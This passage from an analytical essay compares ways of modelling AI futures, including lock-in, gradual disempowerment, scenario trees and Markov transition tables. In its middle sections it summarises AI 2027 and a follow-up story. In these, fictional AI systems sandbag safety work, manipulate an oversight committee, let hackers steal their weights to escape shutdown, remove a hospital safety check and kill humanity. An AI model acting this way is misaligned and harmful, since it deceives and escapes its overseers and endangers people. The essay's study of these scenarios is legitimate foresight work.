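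Designers might also give the AI a goal they didn't intend, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution seeking lock-in would face an easier version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant power could ban competing systems, which would give it more time.

Even a correct goal might change. Error correction protects the stored data but not the way an AI interprets it after learning something new. An AI built to protect democracy would have to decide what "one person, one vote" means when a person can make a thousand copies of themselves. Waking the original copy of the AI doesn't fully solve this, because someone must first explain the new world to it, and its verdict might depend on the explanation. The surest way to prevent such changes is to stop learning, by banning some kinds of philosophy or halting technological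 progress altogether. But a society that stops too early may never develop the means to leave Earth. Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they can't exclude every source of drift.

A ruler who could keep power for ever may choose not to. MacAskill allows that a world dictator could later give up power, though he thinks this is less likely than in an open society, where critics force leaders to defend their views. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goal its founders couldn't later change. They also describe institutions that would be stable against everything except votes or moral reflection. Such a world would have a nonzero exit rate because its founders chose to leave a way out. We can't tell from technical feasibility alone how many founders would do this.

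### Rule by a superintelligence

*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a forum essay, offers another defence of treating future worlds as final, one that relies on who would be in charge. It sorts the future into twelve "endgames" and ranks them by how good they would be. It makes a self-described "rather large assumption" that the future stays fairly constant, although history looks more like a random walk between good and bad regimes. The essay gives two main reasons to expect the future to be more stable than the past. Science probably has an upper limit, so discovery should eventually slow down. And most plausible superintelligences would have stable values, so a world under their rule would be stable too.

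The second reason applies to fewer of the twelve endgames than it seems to. In seven of them, no superintelligence rules. In one of these seven, humanity never builds superintelligence and history continues. Another, "Major Catastrophe", is a disaster from which the world hasn't recovered after 100 years. A commenter points out that humanity might still recover from it, and the author agrees that it is an outlier.

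For the other five, the essay's argument requires that an AI that takes over against its makers' wishes have stable values. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly leave that case aside. Their safeguards depend on an institution that knows what its AIs should want and keeps checking them, but an AI that escaped control would have to check itself. Tegmark's Prometheus has this problem when it spreads across many computers and must prevent parts of itself from revolting. A superintelligence may well be able to solve it, and would have good reason to try, but the essay would have to argue that its values are stable rather than assume it.

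In the comments, the author makes the more modest claim that these states would dominate the next few centuries or the next millennium. This is easier to defend. At a constant exit rate of 0.1% a year, about 74% of worlds would still be in the same state after 300 years, and 37% after 1,000. But if the claim covers only that period, "endgame" is a misleading name for these states.

### Leaving a state without a deciding event

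Most of the ways out of a world described so far are events, such as a war, a coup or a hack, but a world can also change gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could permanently lose their influence even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, cultures and states serve people. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems need people, which gives them an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Someone can buy a cup of coffee mainly because they earn money by doing useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and they report that labour's share stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work instead, companies have less reason to pay people,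 who then have less money to influence what companies produce.

No one has to intend this. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. An AI system can be copied in moments, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers must obey labour laws and pay social contributions for people but not for software. Once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which makes replacing the remaining professionals more attractive.

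Culture could change in a similar way as AI systems outcompete people at making art and even at companionship. More of the ideas people encounter would then come from machines. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have little financial reason to listen to its citizens, and could use AI to influence or police them.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. People might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion. The result could be *relative disempowerment*, in which people live comfortably but have less and less say in decisions, or *absolute disempowerment*, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because the usual measures, such as economic growth, would look excellent.

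There may be no branch point. Suppose, for example, that the share of economic decisions made by people falls by 3% of its value every year. It drops below one half after 23 years and below one tenth after 76. Someone who counts humans as disempowered at one half will date the change 53 years earlier than someone who sets the threshold at one tenth, and nothing unusual happens in either year. There may still be a last year in which people could have reversed the process, but it need not stand out from the others.

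Some descriptions of gradual loss of control still include events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines it as small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In that version, the final trigger is easy to see but explains little, because a stronger society would have survived it. In the paper's flowchart, which is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI becomes more capable and widely used, replaces human workers, and leaves people unable to afford what they need to survive.

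Drift of this kind could undermine several of Tegmark's worlds. In one of them, Libertarian Utopia, people gradually sell their land to AIs. Every sale is voluntary, but the combined result may be extinction.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that accounts of drift such as Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that reinforces the loss of human influence. He thinks that people who lose jobs or status will interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. The path would then branch or reverse. It would also differ between countries, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and welfare systems.

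Jedlička's evidence is mostly historical. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. People may even act before the technology arrives. He calls a sudden social change caused by the expectation of superintelligence a "social singularity", and notes that it could prevent superintelligence from arriving.

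Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, so the charge that they ignore opposition is too strong. They answer that the same changes would weaken people's means of doing so. Their reply to the historical examples is that every past society depended on human workers, soldiers and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. Refusing, as in a strike, is powerful only when the people who refuse are needed.

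The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, which a simple model helps illustrate. Let *x* be the share of influence that AI systems hold, and suppose the pressure to give them more has a constant strength of 2. Resistance requires both a grievance, which grows with *x*, and some remaining leverage, which shrinks as *x* grows, so let its strength be 10*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from a small share, AI influence rises until resistance equals the pressure, at about 28%. But if a crisis or a crackdown pushes the share above about 72%, people have too little leverage left to stop it from rising to 100%. If the strength of resistance is 7*x*(1 − *x*) instead, it never exceeds 1.75, so AI influence rises more slowly in the middle but doesn't stop there.

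The numbers are invented, but the model shows how Jedlička could be right that resistance will occur while Kulveit and colleagues are right about where the world ends up. His own examples are mixed on whether resistance changes the outcome. He says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he accepts that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

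His criticism succeeds against anyone who presents disempowerment as a single smooth path. It suggests that drift can contain branch points, probably early on, when workers can still strike and governments still depend on income tax. It doesn't show that such a path is unlikely, because that depends on how strongly people resist while they still have leverage, which nobody has measured.

### When an aftermath would begin

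Tegmark's scenarios describe the "aftermath" of the race to build AGI, as though that race had a definite end. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop from human level to systems more capable than large human organisations. They suggest that if progress keeps accelerating, society may go through a series of transformations instead of one large step.

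They reason from recent trends. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by a factor of 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of 3. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. They stress that the estimates are uncertain and that shortages or technical limits could slow or halt progress.

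If such growth continued, the arrival of AGI would be a poor starting date for a lasting world. New technology has helped end past regimes, and a society that had just adapted to one generation of AI would soon face another. The exit rate might rise before it fell. Finnveden and colleagues' argument that technology will stop disrupting society applies only once there is little left to invent, or once one power is strong enough to survive any invention.

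MacAskill would reply that rapid progress also brings that point closer, perhaps within decades. The unstable period could then be short by historical standards. But several of Tegmark's worlds could begin and end during it, each seeming like the aftermath to the people living there.

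## Branching stories and scenario trees

If several of the worlds on Tegmark's list would be temporary, it matters which could lead to which. Writers have described these possible transitions in several forms and often call all of these forms "pathways", although readers can learn different things from each.

A *single story* follows one path from beginning to end. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, is an example. Readers can check whether each event plausibly follows from the last and see what people would know when they had to make a decision. They can't tell from the story what else might have happened or how likely the whole path is.

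A *set of separate trajectories* covers more possibilities in less detail. In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, Seth Baum and colleagues (2019) describe four types, each covering the entire time that civilisation could exist. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays much as it is now. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it. A technological transformation trajectory follows a radical breakthrough, and in an astronomical trajectory civilisation expands beyond Earth. Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical changes such as the ageing of the Sun. All four types start from the present, but the classification doesn't identify when they separate. A civilisation could also go through more than one type, for example by recovering from a catastrophe and then settling other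 planets.

A *story with alternative endings* has a single past up to a branch point and then two or more continuations, which readers can compare from the same starting point. Other endings may also be possible, and the ones in the story may not be equally likely.

A *scenario tree* is a diagram of paths that split at branch points and never rejoin. In a full tree, the author includes every continuation that seems possible at each branch point, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. Of the four forms, only a full tree lets a reader calculate how likely an outcome is. However, a full tree soon has too many paths for anyone to describe each in detail.

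### *AI 2027* before the split

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story with alternative endings. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to speed up the research that produces the next. With Agent-1, in early 2026, it makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than humans could alone. Its pace reaches three times the human rate with Agent-2 in January 2027, and about 50 times with Agent-4 by September.

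Two earlier events shape the choice OpenBrain later faces. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so OpenBrain can't count on a long lead. In March, OpenBrain lets its next model, Agent-3, reason in long strings of numbers instead of English. This makes the model more capable, but people can no longer check its reasoning by reading it.

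Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. About 300,000 copies of it work at 50 times human speed, and they plan to design a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Researchers then find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research tasks, as if Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

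In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that a slowdown would give up America's lead. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

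The committee then votes 6–4. In one ending the majority wants to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it wants to slow down.

### The two endings

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is superb at office politics and ensures the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions for a pause, but the President refuses. Over the next two years, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the government, runs much of the economy and directs a military build-up against China, whose own AI is also misaligned. In 2029, the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a new model, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though people believe it will serve both countries. In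 mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. It also brings in outside experts, who question isolated copies about their past research. The copies contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough proof to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can read its plans. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with the 70-fold Agent-4 had reached. The President makes rival American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. By studying Safer-1, researchers find a training method that gives its successor the right goals. A superintelligence, Safer-4, follows in April 2028.

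This ending also has a treaty and a Consensus-1, but only the Chinese AI is misaligned. It secretly betrays China in return for a minority share of the resources in space. China becomes a democracy in 2030 after a bloodless coup that the AIs planned, and most countries join a world government under American control.

The story leaves open whether the Oversight Committee, which controls the superintelligence, gives up this power or keeps it permanently. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the story, considers both plausible. Its short plot summary leaves out this last branch point. The summary describes the ending as a committee takeover, but adds that most of what the committee does with its power benefits humanity.

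### How the authors wrote them

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario forward from 2025, repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. They threw the draft away and started again many times before arriving at the race ending. They added the other ending later because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome, starting from roughly the same premises.

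In a note to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project explains that for the slowdown ending it looked for the events most likely to leave humans in control, starting from the same branch point. This is partly backcasting, because the group chose the kind of outcome before working out the steps. The two endings are therefore different kinds of evidence, since the race ending is what the group thought would happen and the slowdown ending is its best attempt to make a good outcome plausible. The matching 6–4 votes do not mean that the two endings are equally likely.

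The slowdown ending isn't a recommendation either. The authors think slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but they reject many later decisions in both endings. They made their recommendations separately, most recently in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

### Changing the premises

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) changes two premises of the story. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists when people discover that it is misaligned. Kokotajlo calls it a flaw in the original slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

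Competition pushes the companies to release their models sooner. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from a hospital's medication system to make it faster, and four patients die. The public and the government therefore take the leaked memo about Agent-4 more seriously. Having more companies also makes it more likely that one builds a trustworthy model, as Elaris does.

Agent-4 plans for trouble before the memo leaks. It helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and it uses that role to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then allies itself with the leading Chinese model. When the President later orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, the order can't eliminate it. Agent-4 later publishes its own weights online, and more than a dozen governments start using it. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre, the AIs negotiate a settlement that gives the Chinese model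 50% of the resources in space and Agent-4 25%. The Elaris model keeps the other 25% for the United States and its allies.

Veld was surprised at how much his ending resembled the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Both have a treaty, a Consensus-1 and a world government under American leadership. He had tried two other endings and found problems with each. He doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or only his imagination, since he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

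It is also hard to tell which premise made the difference, because Veld changed both at once. He made smaller changes too, such as making alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. Separating the two main effects would take two more stories: one with close competitors and an Agent-4 that accepts shutdown, and one with a dominant OpenBrain and an Agent-4 that resists.

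### Five stories with ten endings

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *The future of AI*, a broader set of five stories with two endings each. The stories differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one organisation or many develop the most advanced systems.

| Story | What decides between the endings | Ending A | Ending B |
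|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Whether a huge training run produces a reliable AI agent | It doesn't, and people adapt to useful but limited AI | It does, similar models spread freely, and cybercrime surges |
| Big AI | How the US restricts open models, and how Europe responds | Europe builds a competitive open alternative | A few American companies can cut Europe off |
| Diplomacy | Whether researchers learn to detect and prevent deception by AI | Countries agree on a licensing system | Mistrust grows and a pause starts to break down |
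| Arms race | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it | The US and China go to war | A nuclear stand-off leads to an uneasy truce |
| Take-off | Whether AI systems really serve people or only pretend to | AI brings abundance and helps to govern | Humans lose control |

Only some of these splits are decisions. In Arms race, the Chinese President could choose differently. In Plateau, a company chooses to attempt the training run, but nobody chooses whether it succeeds. In Take-off, the AI systems may have acquired their real goals long before people find out what they are, so when the two endings diverge, people may be learning which path they were already on.

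Several of the splits also combine more than one event. In Plateau, a crime wave happens only if a training run succeeds, a second company releases a similar model with open weights (which anyone can download), and someone then breaks that model's safeguards. In Arms race, the United States responds to the blockade with an ultimatum and then makes concessions. If it had refused to make concessions, the blockade could also have ended in war. A full tree would have a separate branch point for each of these events.

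The Centre chose its stories partly to be diverse and thought-provoking, and it gives no probabilities. Having ten endings therefore doesn't mean that each has a 10% chance.

### Branching on limits instead of events

Koichi Takahashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, uses branch points that aren't events in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). The paper describes four outcomes. In the *singleton* outcome, the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. In the *multipolar* outcome, such an advantage is technically possible, but politics or competition among AIs prevents it. In the *ecosystem* outcome, such an advantage isn't possible, and many AIs depend on one another in a system that people can't realistically stop. In the *upper-bound* outcome, the AIs that people build, and any that those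 AIs build in turn, never reach human level.

The outcome depends on six possible constraints. They limit an AI's autonomy, its ability to improve its own structure, its energy efficiency, how fast it can renew its physical infrastructure, how far one AI can get ahead of others, and how well it can operate across distance. Distance matters because no signal travels faster than light, so widely separated parts of an AI can't act as a single agent without delay.

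If each constraint either holds or doesn't, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations for only four outcomes, so some combinations must share an outcome. But most of these constraints are lasting facts about physics, computing or economics. A government could fund research to find out how strong they are, but it couldn't change a physical limit such as the speed of light. Takahashi's scheme is therefore more useful for working out which futures are possible than for knowing when to act.

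### Working backwards from a catastrophe

*A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis*, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum (2016), starts from the outcome. Its model, ASI-PATH, uses a *fault tree*, a diagram engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes. The failure is called the *top event*, and here it is a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Gates* show how the events below combine to cause it. An AND gate requires all the events beneath it to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one.

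In a simplified version of the model, an AND gate joins three conditions: an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, it has unsafe goals, and nothing deters it from acting on them. An OR gate can then separate two possible causes of unsafe goals. The designers might specify a bad goal, or training might produce a goal they didn't specify.

Suppose these two causes are independent and have probabilities of 10% and 30%. The chance of at least one is

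1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.3) = 0.37

If the chance of a decisive advantage is 40%, and the chance that nothing deters an unsafe AI with that advantage is 80%, the probability of the top event is 0.4 × 0.37 × 0.8, or about 12%. All these numbers are invented.

Barrett and Baum combine the fault tree with an *influence diagram*, which has arrows from possible interventions to the events they would make less likely. Where an intervention acts in the tree affects how much it helps. Halving the chance that an AI gains a decisive advantage halves the total risk, to about 6%, because that event feeds directly into the AND gate. Halving the chance that training produces a bad goal lowers the risk only to about 7.5%, because the designers could still specify one.

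This makes a fault tree useful to someone who wants to prevent a particular disaster. It is a poor guide to the future as a whole, because it groups utopia, stagnation and nuclear war together as outcomes without an ASI catastrophe. It also doesn't usually show the order of events. Barrett and Baum's tree covers only AIs that become superintelligent by repeatedly improving themselves, so the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would need a different tree.

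### The arithmetic of trees

In a scenario tree, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each one conditional on the steps before it:

P(path) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*) × …

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* requires at least five things to go right. The committee must vote to slow down, researchers must prove that Agent-4 is lying, rival companies must give up their computing power, the new training method must work, and the treaty must hold. If each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, even though each step is more likely than not.

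The probability of each step in a scenario tree should be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose we don't know whether AI alignment is easy or hard, and consider each equally likely. If it is easy, each of five steps independently has a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 45% chance. Each step's chance averages 70%, but the chance that all five succeed is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.45⁵, or about 40%. Multiplying the five averages gives only 17%, because it ignores that success at one step is evidence that alignment is easy and that the next step will succeed too.

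The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it. The following table uses invented numbers for a committee with a 40% chance of voting to race. AI takes over in 70% of cases after that vote, and in 30% of cases after a vote to slow down.

| Vote | Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | AI takeover | 0.4 × 0.7 | 28% |
| Race | Humans keep control | 0.4 × 0.3 | 12% |
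| Slow down | AI takeover | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| Slow down | Humans keep control | 0.6 × 0.7 | 42% |

The total chance of AI takeover is 28% + 18% = 46%. *AI 2027* tells only the first and last of these four stories. The other two have a combined probability of 30% in this example, and omitting them could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the vote alone determines the outcome.

Trees also grow quickly. Ten branch points in a row produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings with two options each, or 3¹⁰ = 59,049 with three. Veld's story is about 6,000 words long, so writing one of that length for each of 1,024 endings would take more than six million words. Even without the stories, someone would have to estimate 1,023 probabilities, one for each point where the two-option tree branches.

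### What pruning hides

Authors therefore *prune* their trees, leaving some branches out. Even when each dropped branch is unlikely, the losses add up. If an author drops a branch with a 10% chance at each of ten points, the remaining tree covers only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total probability. The true future is then more likely to be in a dropped branch, even though the author kept the likelier option every time.

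Some of the missing branches are plausible. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would be no memo, leak or vote. They also left out a more hopeful branch. In another note, AI Futures Project says the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in readable English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice.

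Convenience affects pruning too. In Veld's story, the treaty could collapse, and the misaligned AIs would then try to take over during a world war. Veld finds it hard to say whether this is more likely than the treaty holding, and he followed the branch where it holds largely because it was easier to model. His choice is understandable, but wars are generally hard to model, so if many authors make the same choice, readers will see too few stories about war.

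Which branches to prune depends on the tree's purpose. If a government is using the tree to prepare for disasters, an unlikely branch with terrible consequences may be worth keeping. An author can also include a branch called "anything else", with a probability but no story, to show readers how much probability the other branches leave out.

### What makes a branch point real

We can measure how much a branch point matters by how far it changes the chances of later outcomes. In the table above, the vote changes the chance of AI takeover from 70% to 30%, or by 40 percentage points. If slowing down only reduced the chance to 68%, the vote would hardly matter, even though it would be just as dramatic.

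A close vote isn't necessarily a branch point, because a narrow margin doesn't prove that the result was uncertain. Only two people would have to change their minds to reverse a 6–4 vote, but if six members always vote for speed and four always vote for caution, the committee will divide 6–4 every time. Even a unanimous vote may have been in doubt until the last witness spoke.

People can also reverse a decision. In the race ending, the last month in which humans could plausibly have regained control is probably December 2027, about two months after the vote. Suppose the committee has a 25% chance of changing its mind in time, and that this would be as good as slowing down at once. The chance of takeover after a vote to race is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, so the first vote changes the chance of takeover by 30 percentage points instead of 40.

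The visible decision may also come too late. In Veld's version, Agent-4 lets the Chinese hackers take a copy, and nobody at OpenBrain notices. The President's later order to shut Agent-4 down looks like the turning point, but the theft has already limited what the order can achieve. Similarly, AI Futures Project suggests that the struggle over who controls the superintelligence would most likely take place in 2028, and that the committee's members would know the result by 2030 even if the public didn't.

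A slow trend is harder to represent with branch points. Throughout 2027, OpenBrain hands over more of its work to AI. By June, most of its human researchers can't usefully contribute, and by September Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity. Suppose the chance of successfully shutting the AI down falls by five percentage points a month, from 90% to 10% over 16 months. The total change is twice as large as the effect of the vote in the table, but it is spread evenly across the months, so no single month stands out as a branch point.

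An author can still represent a trend in a tree by adding branches at regular dates. Every January, for instance, the company could hand over work faster than before, at the same pace or more slowly. After ten years the tree has 59,049 endings, but there are only 66 different results if all that matters is how many years the company chose each option. In that case, a company that speeds up in the second year and slows down in the third ends up in the same position as one that does the reverse, but the two paths stay separate in the tree because its branches never rejoin.

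## State-transition models

A *state-transition model* consists of a set of states and the probability of moving from each one to each other. Every state appears only once, however many routes lead to it, so two paths that reach the same state meet there. In snakes and ladders, for example, players can reach square 40 through thousands of different sequences of dice rolls, but the board has only one square 40. A snake can take players back to a square they have already passed, and the game ends on the last square.

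The possibility of returning to an earlier state matters for AI, since countries could race to develop it, agree to slow down, and then do both again. A tree needs a new branch for every reversal. With two temporary states and two permanent ones, it would have 3,070 endings after ten yearly steps, while a state-transition diagram would still have four states.

### The transition table

To build the model, an author lists the states down the side of a table and again across the top. Each row gives the chances of moving from that row's state to each state in one step, including the chance of staying in the same state, so the row must add up to 1. This table is called a transition matrix, *P*, and its entry *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance of moving from state *i* to state *j* in one step. Multiplying the starting probabilities by *P* *n* times gives the probabilities after *n* steps.

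This works only under the *Markov assumption*, which is that the next step depends on the present state and not on how the world got there. If *X*ₜ is the state at time *t*, then

P(*X*ₜ₊₁ = *j* given *X*ₜ = *i* and all earlier states) = P(*X*ₜ₊₁ = *j* given *X*ₜ = *i*) = *p*ᵢⱼ

Snakes and ladders satisfies the assumption, because a player on square 40 has the same prospects whether they climbed a ladder or slid down a snake to get there. Blackjack doesn't satisfy it if the state is only the current hand, because the cards dealt in earlier hands affect which cards are left in the pack.

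### A race that can slow down and start again

The following example uses invented numbers and one-year steps. In the *race* state, companies and countries develop AI as fast as they can. In the *slowdown* state, something such as a treaty holds them back. The other two states are a good lock-in and a bad lock-in, which are absorbing in this example, though real ones might not be.

| State this year | Race next year | Slowdown next year | Good lock-in next year | Bad lock-in next year |
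|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Slowdown | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Good lock-in | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad lock-in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *r* be the chance of eventually reaching the good lock-in from a race, and *s* the chance of reaching it from a slowdown. A racing world has a 5% chance of getting there next year. It also has a 60% chance of still racing, in which case its prospects are *r* again, and a 20% chance of moving to a slowdown, where they are *s*. The same reasoning applies to a slowdown, so

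*r* = 0.05 + 0.6*r* + 0.2*s*

*s* = 0.15 + 0.1*r* + 0.7*s*

The second equation simplifies to *s* = 0.5 + *r*/3. Substituting this into the first gives *r* = 0.45, and therefore *s* = 0.65. The chance of the good ending is 45% starting from a race and 65% starting from a slowdown. In each case, the bad ending has the remaining probability, because the world eventually reaches one of the two endings.

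The method works for any number of temporary states. If *a*ᵢ is the chance of reaching a particular absorbing state from state *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the chance of moving there in one step, then

*a*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ + Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ

where the sum covers the temporary states. This gives one equation for each temporary state, and a computer can solve hundreds of them at once.

We can check the answer by multiplying the average number of years spent in each state by that state's yearly chance of the good ending, then adding the results. The yearly chance is 5% in a race and 15% in a slowdown. A world that starts in a race spends an average of three years racing and two in a slowdown before lock-in, so its chance of the good ending is 3 × 5% + 2 × 15% = 45%. A world that starts in a slowdown spends an average of one year racing and four in a slowdown, so its chance is 1 × 5% + 4 × 15% = 65%.

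Both temporary states have a 20% chance of lock-in each year, so the average wait from either is five years. In this example, slowing down makes the lock-in more likely to be good but doesn't lengthen the average wait.

### Comparing two policies

Suppose a government can pay for one of two policies. A diplomatic campaign would raise the yearly chance that a race becomes a slowdown, from 0.2 to 0.25. Better inspections would lower the yearly chance that a slowdown relapses into a race, from 0.1 to 0.05. In both cases, the chance of staying in the present state changes so that the row still sums to 1.

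| Policy | Good ending, starting from a race | Good ending, starting from a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| Diplomatic campaign | 47.7% | 65.9% |
| Better inspections | 47.2% | 69.4% |

The campaign is slightly better if the world is racing, and inspections are clearly better if it has already slowed down. The ranking depends on how long the world spends in each state. The campaign helps only in racing years, and a world that has already slowed down will have just one of those on average. An end-state list with the entry "45% good, 55% bad" can't be used to compare the policies, and it doesn't show that the 45% applies only to a world that is still racing.

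To put a policy of "more slowdowns" into the table, a modeler must also decide which outcome the policy makes less likely. The campaign's extra five percentage points came from years in which the race would have continued. If they came from years that would have ended in a bad lock-in, the chance of a good ending from a race would rise to 55.3% instead of 47.7%.

### Civilisations that collapse and recover

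The most developed models of this kind describe what happens to civilisation after a catastrophe. A series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum considers how bad a catastrophe would be if it didn't kill everyone. The usual answer depends on whether humanity would recover, but the series argues that one recovery isn't enough, because a rebuilt civilisation could collapse again before it became secure.

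Its simplest model has states for preindustrial and industrial societies, and for a "time of perils" in which people have technology that could destroy their civilisation but no self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth. A civilisation that gets through this period becomes multiplanetary and then interstellar. The two absorbing states are extinction and interstellar civilisation, which the model treats as permanently safe. A disaster can send civilisation back to an earlier state, from which it may recover, and the model sets no limit on how many times this can happen.

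An online calculator lets users enter their own probabilities and compare the results. In one early set of guesses by the series' author, humanity has a 52% chance of becoming interstellar from its present state, but only 23% after falling back to preindustrial technology. Extinction would lower the chance by 52 percentage points and the fall would lower it by 29, so the fall would be 56% as bad as extinction if becoming interstellar is all that matters. A list of end states can't include this loss, because a recovering preindustrial society isn't a final state.

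The result depends heavily on the guesses. A fuller version of the calculator has about 65 parameters. Falling back to preindustrial technology is 44% as bad as extinction with pessimistic inputs and 17% as bad with optimistic ones. One commenter, who thinks a non-AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely to cause extinction or permanent collapse, saw more value in standard cost-effectiveness analyses. The series' author replied that a disaster with almost no chance of killing everyone could still use up materials that later civilisations would need. The commenter still preferred the standard analyses but accepted that the model could be useful to people with different views.

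AI fits awkwardly into this scheme because the calculators treat risks as recurring each year. That suits nuclear weapons, but the author expects advanced AI to be mostly a one-off risk, since it would quickly lead to extinction, lasting safety or merely a powerful new tool. The author proposes separate sets of states for the time before and after advanced AI arrives, but the published calculators don't include them.

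*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) presents snapshots of ten possible civilisations in the year 3000, including "Deus Ex Machina", in which sentient AI leaves Earth and builds huge structures across the solar system. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis then simulated 1,000 years of change for each of the ten. In their model, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for some decades, and restarts with part of the original stock.

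"Living with the Land", for example, starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then lies dormant for a century and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. If this cycle repeats, civilisation is active for 384 of the 1,000 years. Blanco and colleagues report that the active share ranges from about 38% to 100% across the ten futures. The rate of resource use and the share of resources restored after a collapse affect the results most.

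The paper acknowledges that its values for collapse and recovery are internally consistent assumptions, not observations. The model's design also limits what it can show about final outcomes. Every collapse leads to a recovery, even one caused by an "existential" hazard, so nobody can use the model to calculate the chance of extinction. Each of the ten futures has its own fixed settings, so a civilisation can collapse and recover within "Deus Ex Machina" but can't move to another future on the list.

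### Models of AI futures

Few published models of AI futures have explicit world states and probabilities of moving between them. One of the closest is a simulation on a small blog by asentientai (2025). It combines slow or sudden AI progress with coordinated or fragmented regulation, which gives four scenarios, each with its own transition table. Because regulation is part of the scenario, a new treaty would mean switching to another table instead of moving to another state.

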